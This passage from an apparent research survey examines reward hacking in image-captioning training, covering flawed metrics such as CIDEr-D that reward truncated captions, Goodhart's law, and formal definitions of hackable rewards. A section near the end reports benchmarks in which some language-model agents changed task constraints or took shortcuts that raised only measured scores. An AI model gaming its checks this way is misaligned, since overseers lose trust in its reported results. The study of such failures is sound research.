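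$$D_t = \sigma\big(f(w_t, s_t) - \log \pi(w_t)\big),$$

where $s_t$ represents the sentence so far and $f$ is the learned reward. The captioner tries to raise the quantity in brackets. Subtracting $\log\pi$ favours words that the model rarely uses, so always choosing the most common noun is no longer the best strategy. In theory, training settles when the captioner's probabilities match human usage. In the earlier lake example, the model should then keep all four final nouns.

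Li and Chen call their version rAIRL. To preserve variety, it adds a term that also trains the captioner on the words of human captions. For 500 test pictures, five people each picked the best of five captions. They chose rAIRL's 41.3% of the time, the cross-entropy model's 16.1% and the SCST model's 8.7%. A grammar checker found errors in 0.75% of rAIRL's captions and 5.64% of the SCST model's.

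That comparison probably overstates the benefit of a learned reward. Three of the eight SCST captions printed with their scores stop mid-phrase, as in "a woman holding a pair of scissors in a". Much of the dislike may come from this fault, which counting the end token could have fixed. The paper also gives the SCST model's reward as SPICE in one place and CIDEr in another.

The scissors caption has a SPICE score of 26.7. Another model's caption for the same picture is identical except that it lacks "in a", and it scores 23.1. SPICE can evidently reward a fragment, which is another reason not to rely on it to prevent truncated endings. Fragments can also make captions look original. The SCST model had the highest share of captions that did not occur in the training data (88.5%), but it used the smallest share of the human vocabulary.

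To test whether the word rewards identify errors, Li and Chen rewrote captions from the word where the reward fell sharply. Compared with rewriting from a random word, this changed CIDEr by between −0.5 and +4.1 points, depending on which model had written the caption. The learned reward may be a better training signal than CIDEr, but it agreed slightly less well with people's ratings of the correctness of finished captions (a rank correlation of 0.35, against 0.37 for CIDEr).

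### How well the alternatives agree with people

In their survey, Berger and colleagues tested 15 published scores on the same sets of human judgments. In the table, the Polaris column gives the correlation with people's ratings, multiplied by 100. The other columns show how often the higher-scoring caption was also the one people preferred, where chance is 50%.

| Score | Polaris ratings | Two correct human captions | Two machine captions | Original or corrected caption |
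|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIDEr | 52.1 | 65.6% | 64.9% | 54.3% |
| CLIPScore (CLIP-S) | 51.5 | 56.1% | 71.2% | 80.8% |
| PACScore (PAC-S) | 52.4 | 60.4% | 72.9% | 77.2% |
| MPNetScore | 53.6 | 71.9% | 79.0% | 72.7% |
| Polos | 57.8 | 69.5% | 78.5% | 73.0% |

MPNetScore compares sentence vectors of the caption and the references. Polos is a network trained to predict human ratings, and its paper also introduced the Polaris collection.

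CLIPScore is far better than CIDEr at detecting that a person has corrected an error, but worse at choosing between two correct human captions. The second comparison puts CLIPScore at a disadvantage because people judged the captions by their closeness to a reference, which CLIPScore does not use.

All four learned scores beat CIDEr at comparing two machine captions, the comparison that matters most for a reward. But here too, good agreement with human judgements on ordinary captions is weak evidence that a score will work as a reward. CLIPScore beats CIDEr by six points in this test, yet using it as the SCST reward produced far worse captions. A short training run, followed by reading the captions, is therefore more informative than the correlation alone when choosing a reward. MPNetScore and Polos look promising on these figures, though both still need reference captions.

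### Making captions longer

*The Devil is in the EOS* trains a captioning model without a score. At each step, the model writes a caption, and training makes the end token less probable at the point where the model used it. Training updates only the layers that connect the image network to the language model, and it continues until captions reach 60 tokens. The method assumes that a model trained on short captions can already write longer ones.

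| Model | Words per caption | Reference objects named | Named objects not in the references |
|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP-2 OPT | 9.6 → 28.7 | 48.6% → 60.8% | 2.5% → 6.2% |
| BLIP-2 T5 | 9.6 → 34.1 | 43.8% → 60.8% | 2.4% → 7.3% |
| PaliGemma | 10.1 → 21.1 | 54.9% → 57.9% | 3.8% → 4.3% |

Captions became two to four times as long and named more of the right objects, but also more wrong ones. The last column overstates the errors, because a real object counts as wrong if the short COCO references don't mention it. Blocking the end token when the trained model writes was much worse, producing several short captions strung together. GPT-4 rated this text as less coherent for every model and collection.

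CIDEr is useless for evaluating such captions against long references. On DOCCI, whose descriptions average 136 words, the three lengthened models scored between 0.00 and 0.51, and even a model built for detailed captions scored only 2.23. The paper's explanation is that longer texts have more n-grams that can fail to match. Captioning papers usually mean CIDEr-D when they write "CIDEr", and if that is the case here, the length penalty is a simpler explanation. A difference of 30 words multiplies the score by about 0.000004, however good the caption is. As a reward, CIDEr-D would then give nearly every sampled caption a score of zero, and SCST would have no training signal. The length penalty would have to be widened before CIDEr-D could be used on such data.

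The paper also argues that the new details spread through the caption instead of collecting at the end, because making an early ending less likely changes the probabilities of whole sentences, including their earlier words. That is possible, but the paper offers examples instead of a measurement by position. In its main example, a picture of two children by a Christmas tree, all three lengthened captions mention the house and its lights last.

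### Where long captions go wrong

If added text tends to come last, errors may also be more common there. In *Exploring Causes and Mitigation of Hallucinations in Large Vision Language Models*, Sun, Atarashi and colleagues (2025) examined 16,000 human-checked captions from InstructBLIP and found inaccurate passages mainly in the later part of the captions. They suggest that early mistakes lead to further ones, and that models follow a learned template even when they have little left to describe.

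Zheng, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Why LVLMs Are More Prone to Hallucinations in Longer Responses*, tested whether length itself causes models to invent objects. In three older models, invented objects appeared mostly late in the response. They appeared earlier when the researchers cropped each picture to its central third or put two sentences of description in the prompt. Both changes leave the model with less to describe, so it probably invents objects because it runs out of things it can see. The inventions were not random, since about 70% of them recurred when the researchers asked about the same picture in other words.

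Newer models show a different pattern. For *HalDec-Bench*, Saito, Shinoda and colleagues (2025) had people check about 93,000 sentences from ten captioning models. Errors were least common in the first sentence, most common in the second to fourth, and less common after the sixth. Saito and colleagues think this is because late sentences are often closing remarks, which contain little that could be wrong. Hu, Yang and colleagues similarly found that the last quarter of a long caption has the most generic content. Researchers should therefore count correct details as well as mistakes, because a low error rate at the end of a caption can mean that the ending has little specific content.

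Errors have also become rarer. *HalDec-Bench* found them in 26.6% of sentences from the older ShareGPT captioner and 6.5% of those from GPT-5. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors* (2026) found very few invented objects in captions from multimodal language models, but more in captions from earlier systems.

Errors also depend on position within a phrase. Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Multimodal Hallucination via Phase-wise Self-reward*, split captions by LLaVA-1.5, an older model, into short segments and found that errors peaked at the start of each one. They trained a CLIP-based reward model to score each segment during captioning, and the captioner tries another wording if the score is too low. On one benchmark, this cut the share of invented objects from 7.8% to 3.9%, but the share of real objects covered also fell, from 51.0% to 48.2%. The captioner needs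 no further training, so it can't learn to exploit the reward, although the search can still select wordings that the reward model wrongly scores highly.

### Position and length in learned judges

Scoring long captions requires a model that can detect small errors, and CLIP-type models appear too weak for this. Saito and colleagues measured how often a model scores a correct sentence higher than an incorrect one. Two older image-text models, TripletCLIP and BLIP, averaged 52%, barely better than chance. Among the large vision-language models they tested, Gemini-3-Pro had the highest average, 79.8%.

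Of these larger judges, the two whose scores the paper plots by position, GPT-4o and Llama-4, gave higher scores to sentences from the beginning of a caption, whether or not those sentences were correct. They scored each sentence alone, without being told its position, so the bias must come from what early sentences are like. Saito and colleagues suggest that early sentences score higher because they give a general overview of the scene. Used as a reward, such a judge could favour bland statements anywhere in a caption. Checking claims one at a time, as newer rewards for video captions do, would not by itself remove this bias.

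Judges also tend to mark their own mistakes leniently. Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy fell to 54.2% on captions it had written, so a captioner should not be the only judge of its own captions. Not seeing the picture also limits a judge. When GPT-3.5 used only the references to compare DiCO's captions with those from SCST on PAC-S, it chose DiCO's 51.5% of the time, while people found DiCO's more correct 59.4% of the time. Berger and colleagues left out judges that need access to a closed model, so their survey doesn't compare these with Polos or MPNetScore.

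None of the learned scores gives a word more weight because more n-grams contain it, so CIDEr-D's edge effect disappears. Some positions can still be favoured because of the kind of content that usually appears there, or because of the order in which the captioner writes. With CLIP-S, a preference for length is the clearer risk, since training on it produced 20-word captions. Even with the grammar term, the seven printed captions average 14 words, compared with 10 after CIDEr training, though some of the extra length is real detail.

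Researchers could test a whole-caption score before training on it. They could move a correct phrase from the end of a caption to the beginning, keeping the grammar intact, to see whether its position changes the score. They could also add a phrase that is true of almost any picture to see whether the score rewards length alone.

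## Deciding how far to optimise an imperfect reward

Tests like these can expose some faults before training starts, but any score a program can compute will sometimes differ from people's judgements. Training then favours the captions that the score overrates. A team therefore has to decide both which score to use and how hard to optimise it.

### Goodhart's law and its four kinds

The economist Charles Goodhart warned in a 1975 paper on British monetary policy that a statistical pattern usually breaks down when somebody tries to use it for control. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) attributes the better-known wording, that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target, to Keith Hoskin in 1996. Under the closely related Campbell's law, the more heavily decisions depend on a social indicator, the more people corrupt it.

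Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four mechanisms. In regressional Goodhart, the measure equals the goal plus random noise, so the cases with the highest measure are partly just lucky. If both are normally distributed, the share of each extra point that is real is

$$\frac{\text{Var(goal)}}{\text{Var(goal)}+\text{Var(noise)}},$$

which is one half when the variances are equal. Quality still rises with the score, only more slowly. In captioning, the noise is the accidental wording of five references. This fits well when someone picks the best-scoring of several captions for one picture. It fits a trained captioner less well, because much of that luck averages out over 113,287 training pictures.

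In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches cases so unusual that the relationship between measure and goal no longer holds. The 30-word captions from SPICE training and the strings of junk words from CLIP-S training are clear examples. People had compared these scores with human judgement on ordinary sentences, so they had little evidence of how well the scores would work on captions like these.

Causal Goodhart occurs when a measure is correlated with the goal, but changing the measure directly doesn't advance the goal. People who notice more in a picture tend to write more, so longer captions tend to be more informative, but lengthening a caption doesn't in itself add information. Dos Santos and colleagues found that models trained on CIDEr-D matched the length of the references partly by repeating the same word several times, despite the clipping meant to discourage this.

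Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party with its own goals. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the (possibly untrue) story that British officials in India paid for dead cobras and people responded by breeding cobras. A captioner has only the goal that training gives it, but rewarding it according to its score resembles the cobra bounty.

Manheim and Garrabrant allow their categories to overlap, and truncated endings fit more than one. They are extremal, because people hardly ever stop a caption after "with a". They also resemble the cobra story, in which someone changes a factor that had stayed constant while the measure still worked. For captions, that factor is whether the sentence is complete.

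Loss of variety fits Goodhart's law poorly. Even if every caption's score were right, the captions could still be monotonous as a set, because the reward leaves out variety, which people want. CIDEr-D's lower weight on words at the edges of a sentence isn't a Goodhart effect at all, since it is part of the score before any model is trained on it.

### Agreement on ordinary captions

Liu, Zhu and colleagues set two requirements for a captioning score. Captions that people consider good should score high, and captions that score high should be ones people consider good. They judged that SPICE meets only the first. The second matters more when the score is used as a reward, because training pushes the model towards captions that score high.

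A correlation measured on ordinary captions is a poor test of the second requirement because captions that violate it are rare. Suppose a score equals quality plus noise of equal variance, which gives a correlation of 0.71. Suppose also that a truncated ending lowers quality by two standard deviations but raises the score by one. If 0.1% of captions are truncated, as in one captioner before reinforcement learning, the correlation is still 0.70. With the same scoring program, it falls to 0.24 if half are truncated.

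Even without any training on the score, its agreement with human ratings on one group of captions may not extend to another. Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2021), in *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, rated captions of 500 pictures for accuracy and coverage of the important content. CIDEr ranked four captioning models in the same order as the ratings did. But it scored human captions below the best model's, at 111.5 against 141.8, although the human captions had the higher average rating, 4.56 out of 5 against 4.25. For individual captions, CIDEr's correlation with the ratings was 0.33 on the machines' captions and 0.23 once the human ones were included. Vedantam and colleagues had expected CIDEr to keep working well as captioners improved.

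The harm done by selecting on an imperfect measure also depends on the size of its largest errors. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) shows that normally distributed errors do little harm, but if very large errors are more common than very large differences in quality, the measure and the goal can be negatively correlated among the top scores. CIDEr-D can't exceed 10, which limits its errors, but typical captions score about 1, so an error can still be much larger than a typical score.

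### What it means for a reward to be hackable

Skalse, Howe and colleagues gave the first formal definition of reward hacking in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. In their terms, a captioner with fixed parameters is a policy. Let $J_1(\pi)$ and $J_2(\pi)$ be the average rewards that policy $\pi$ gets under two reward functions. The pair is hackable if two of the available policies satisfy

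$$J_1(\pi) < J_1(\pi') \quad\text{and}\quad J_2(\pi) > J_2(\pi').$$

If $J_1$ is the proxy and $J_2$ the true quality, moving from $\pi$ to $\pi'$ raises the score and makes the captions worse.

Their main theorem covers any set of policies that includes a region, however small, where all the probabilities can vary freely. On such a set, an unhackable proxy must rank every policy exactly as the true reward does, unless one of the two rewards is constant. An invented example shows why this is so demanding:

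| Policy | Average human rating | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Always writes a specific caption | 10 | 10 |
| Always writes a generic caption | 6 | 3 |
| Always writes a fragment | 0 | 0 |
| Writes the specific caption half the time and the fragment half the time | 5 | 5 |

The score ranks the three captions correctly, but it ranks the mixture above the generic caption, while people would prefer the generic one. The score therefore has to get the distances between single captions right as well as their order. Greedy decoding doesn't avoid this problem, since a model can write the specific caption for one picture and a fragment for the next.

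The theorem still holds if we consider only policies that nearly maximise the proxy, or only nearly deterministic ones. But for a finite set of policies, every true reward has some unhackable proxy that is neither constant nor equivalent to it. For example, if the only policies available were those in the first three rows of the table, a score of 10 for the specific caption and 0 for the other two would never contradict the ratings, although it would miss the difference between the generic caption and the fragment. CIDEr-D isn't an unhackable proxy, because it scores some fragments higher than complete captions.

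The theorem rules out a guarantee, but it doesn't imply that training will do harm. Skalse and colleagues write that their definition is arguably too strict and that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Under the definition, a single pair of policies in the wrong order makes a reward hackable, even if training would never visit that pair. The definition also doesn't distinguish between a good caption with a low score and a bad one with a high score, although training is much less likely to find the first kind.

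*Correlated Proxies* (2024) offers a more practical definition. The proxy must correlate with the true reward under a base policy, and hacking occurs when the optimised policy gets less true reward than the base policy. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) notes that this is less strict than Skalse and colleagues' definition. For captions, the natural base policy is the model after cross-entropy training. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (2026) applies the term to any behaviour that raises the proxy and lowers the true reward. Under that definition, adding "with a" is hacking even if the model's captions have improved overall.

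### Paying for partial captions

Giving a model some of its reward before the caption is finished would make credit assignment easier, but it can change what the model learns. In a 1998 experiment, Randlov and Alstrom rewarded an agent for riding a bicycle towards a goal, and it learned to ride in circles, collecting the reward again and again.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, worked out which extra rewards are safe. Assign a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to every state $s$, which for a captioner is the caption so far. The extra reward for moving from $s$ to $s'$ must be

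$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s),$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, normally 1 in captioning. The best policy then stays the same. Without further assumptions about the task, any other kind of added reward may change it. Riding away from the goal would now cost as much as riding towards it had earned, so circling would bring nothing.

Over a whole caption, these added rewards sum to the potential of the finished caption minus that of the empty one. The guarantee holds only if every finished caption has the same potential, usually zero. Suppose a program adds 0.5 points for each word that occurs in a reference. A caption that ends in "with a" may then gain an extra point, which makes truncated endings more attractive. If the program subtracts all these bonuses when the model picks the end token, each caption's total is again its CIDEr-D score.

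Another option is to split the CIDEr-D score across the words, rewarding each word by the amount it raises the score of the partial caption. For a perfect copy of the ten-word reference, with equal weights and no end token, the first word receives 0.26 points, the fourth 1.43 and the last 0.75. These rewards are unequal, but they add up to the final score of 10. The best caption stays the same only if training also credits each word with the rewards that come after it, because crediting a word with only its own reward would undervalue a good opening.

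Self-critical n-step training assigns credit to each word by the same principle, using the expected final score as the potential, which is why the credits added up to the ordinary SCST advantage.

Potential-based shaping does not correct the reward. If a fragment is the best caption under CIDEr-D, it remains the best after shaping, and the model may find it sooner. The guarantee that shaping preserves the best policy also doesn't extend to the policy a team has when it stops training. *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* notes that most successful applications in robotics used simpler added rewards that lack this guarantee.

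### Curves of proxy and true reward

In 2022, Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how true reward changes as a language model is optimised further against a proxy. Human ratings were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges and called its score the gold reward. They trained smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on its preference labels and optimised language models against these proxies.

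They measured how far a model had moved by its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting model. This is zero if the two give every output the same probability. A model that always writes a caption that used to have a probability of 1% has a divergence of log 100, or 4.6 nats. With $d$ as the square root of the divergence, the gold reward followed

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha-\beta\log d).$$

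In best-of-$n$ sampling, the model writes $n$ answers and the program keeps the one with the highest proxy score. The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy and the method. For example, if $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the best-of-$n$ curve peaks at a divergence of 4 nats, which corresponds to picking the best of about 150 answers. By 16 nats, the gain has fallen to zero. The proxy score kept rising after the gold reward had started to fall, so tracking the proxy score would not have revealed that the peak had passed.

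Gao, Schulman and Hilton fitted the best-of-$n$ formula to results for up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold reward. Larger language models gained less from optimisation than smaller ones, but their gold reward peaked at almost the same divergence. They attribute part of the shortfall in gold reward to regressional Goodhart and the eventual fall mainly to extremal Goodhart.

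*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) later found the same shape in methods that have no separate reward model, using GPT-4's preferences as the true reward. The reinforcement learning formula fitted well, though a quadratic in $d$ did about equally well. Correcting for length did not remove overoptimisation. DiCO, the captioning method that trains on the best of five captions, is closely related to these methods, so its built-in pull towards the starting model does not guarantee that it avoids overoptimisation.

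The main revision concerns the amount of data behind the proxy. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive that the achievable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the proxy and $K$ is the permitted divergence. More divergence stops helping once $K$ exceeds about $\log M$. Ten times as much data therefore justifies only about 2.3 nats of additional drift.

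They tested this with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies trained on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The predicted dependence on $M$ explained between 95% and 99% of the variation in the best gold reward. Growth in proportion to $M$ or its square root fitted much worse. For the smallest proxies, though, $\log M$ without the square root fitted about as well. The experiments selected among answers that a fixed model had already written, so they don't show how well the law holds when training changes the model.

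Nobody appears to have published such a curve for CIDEr-D, with human ratings of captions as the true reward. CIDEr-D isn't learned from comparisons, so it has no $M$. The nearest equivalent is the number of references per picture. More references would make the score depend less on luck in matching their wording, but it still wouldn't measure whether a sentence is complete.

### Reward hacking in recent language models

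Current measurements of reward hacking mostly concern language-model agents, which can exploit the scoring program as well as its formula. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) tested models on tool-use tasks. Some tried to change a task's constraints or took shortcuts that improved only measured performance. DeepSeek-R1-Zero did so in 13.9% of the tests, compared with none for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5.

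*EvalSafetyGap* (2026) compares that last figure with 0.6% for DeepSeek-V3, the model that became R1-Zero after further reinforcement learning. The difference suggests that this training made exploits more common, though a single pair of models is weak evidence. The survey also warns against pooling rates from different tests. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) supports the warning with results from 21 games with planted loopholes, where a model's rate of hacking in one setting did not predict its rate in another. Similarly, a captioner that passes a check for truncated endings could still have a different fault.

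### Safeguards and their weaknesses

The proxy can't show when to stop, so a team should choose other evidence before training. One option is a score that training doesn't optimise. Such a score would have exposed the problem with METEOR as a reward, because training on METEOR lowered the other three overlap scores.

But a held-out score can miss the same errors as the reward, as the other overlap scores did with truncated endings. It should therefore work differently from the reward, for instance by comparing the caption with the picture. Even then it won't catch every error. All the scores that Kasai and colleagues tested, including two based on CLIP, had correlations below 0.1 with human judgements of fluency, partly because nearly all the captions were fluent, which left little variation to detect. A grammar detector or a count of last words is a better check for broken sentences.

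Choosing among saved versions of the model by their held-out score also optimises that score a little. If 20 versions are equally good and the score has some random error, the highest score will on average be 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. Using a separate set of pictures for the final test removes this bias, but it doesn't reveal errors that both the reward and the held-out score miss.

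Reading captions can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure. To have a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects 5% of captions, a reader needs a random sample of 59, and for a fault that affects 1%, a sample of 299. The reader also needs the pictures to notice false details, and several captions per picture to notice a lack of variety. Readers disagree, get tired and can be fooled by a caption that only sounds right. Kasai and colleagues reduced disagreement by writing detailed rules and having a second person check every rating, but these steps make reading slow and expensive.

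Another safeguard is to limit the model's drift by subtracting $\tau$ times the KL divergence from the reward. The best policy under this penalty gives each caption a probability proportional to

$$\pi_0(c)\,e^{r(c)/\tau},$$

where $\pi_0(c)$ is its probability under the starting model and $r(c)$ its reward. The penalty therefore preserves some variety, and how much depends on position. Suppose five ten-word references differ in one word, which is the same in two of them and different in each of the other three. The starting model uses the four options in the same proportions as the references, so it picks the most common one 40% of the time. With equal n-gram weights and $\tau = 0.24$ on CIDEr-D's scale of 0 to 10, the best policy picks it this often:

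| Word that differs | No penalty | With penalty, end token not counted | With penalty, end token counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle word | 100% | 90% | 87% |
| Last word | 100% | 64% | 77% |

The last word keeps more variety than the middle one because the score differs less between the options for the last word. The column without a penalty corresponds to ordinary SCST.

A drift limit can permit bad behaviour while restricting useful changes, because it measures only how unusual the behaviour is. Raising the share of truncated captions from 0.1% to 50% requires a drift of at least 2.8 nats, but a limit of 1 nat still allows the share to reach 22%. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a KL penalty had the same effect on gold reward as stopping earlier, though they caution that this may depend on their settings. They also found that reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence than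 best-of-$n$ for the same improvement, so a limit that suits one method may not suit another.

Early stopping is simpler and needs no extra resources, provided that somebody can tell when quality has peaked. Finding the peak requires human ratings at several points in training, or at least a trustworthy held-out score. Skalse and colleagues note from earlier experiments that quality can also collapse suddenly, and widely spaced checks would miss the moment. Early stopping also does not remove a fault that the reward favours from the start. For loss of variety, the repairs by Shi and colleagues worked better than early stopping.

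Averages can hide a fault that affects only one part of the sentence, so a team should also check variety and errors at each position. Making many comparisons produces false alarms, and ten independent tests at the 5% significance level have about a 40% chance of at least one. A second training run with a different random seed would show which differences recur. People still have to judge whether a difference matters, because repeated endings do no harm if they are correct and the user wants only one caption.

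### The case that n-gram rewards helped

Despite these warnings, training on n-gram scores may have made captions better. Optimising CIDEr-D also raised the other three overlap scores, and Rennie and colleagues thought that their attention models described pictures more accurately afterwards. For a picture of a blue boat against a building, the top caption from the cross-entropy models was "a blue of a building with a blue umbrella on it". After SCST it was "a blue boat is sitting on the side of a building". One picture proves little, and scores that miss the same errors are weak support for each other. But in experiments by Honda and colleagues, RefCLIPScore, which also uses the picture, rose slightly after reinforcement learning too.

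The best evidence comes from Liu, Zhu and colleagues' human ratings. Raters accepted significantly more captions from a model trained on a mixture of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE than from the same model with cross-entropy training alone (p = 0.003). The mixture didn't include SPICE, so scores based on matching words were enough for an improvement, but CIDEr alone might not have been.

Other human comparisons instead favour cross-entropy training. In Li and Chen's test, people chose the cross-entropy model's caption almost twice as often as the SCST model's, although several of the printed SCST captions stop mid-phrase. Cho and colleagues' CLIP-and-grammar model beat the CIDEr-trained model by more than it beat the cross-entropy model, which suggests indirectly that people liked the CIDEr-trained captions less.

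The conflict may come partly from what raters were asked. Liu, Zhu and colleagues told them to call a caption bad if it missed the main objects or included invented ones, and showed them one caption per picture for each model, so the test couldn't detect a loss of variety. If the true reward is the accuracy of a single caption, their mixture was not hacked in the sense of *Correlated Proxies*, because the result was better than the base policy. If the true reward also includes variety, the same kind of training may well count as hacking. The case for an n-gram reward is therefore stronger for a product that shows one short caption per picture than for one that offers users several to choose from.
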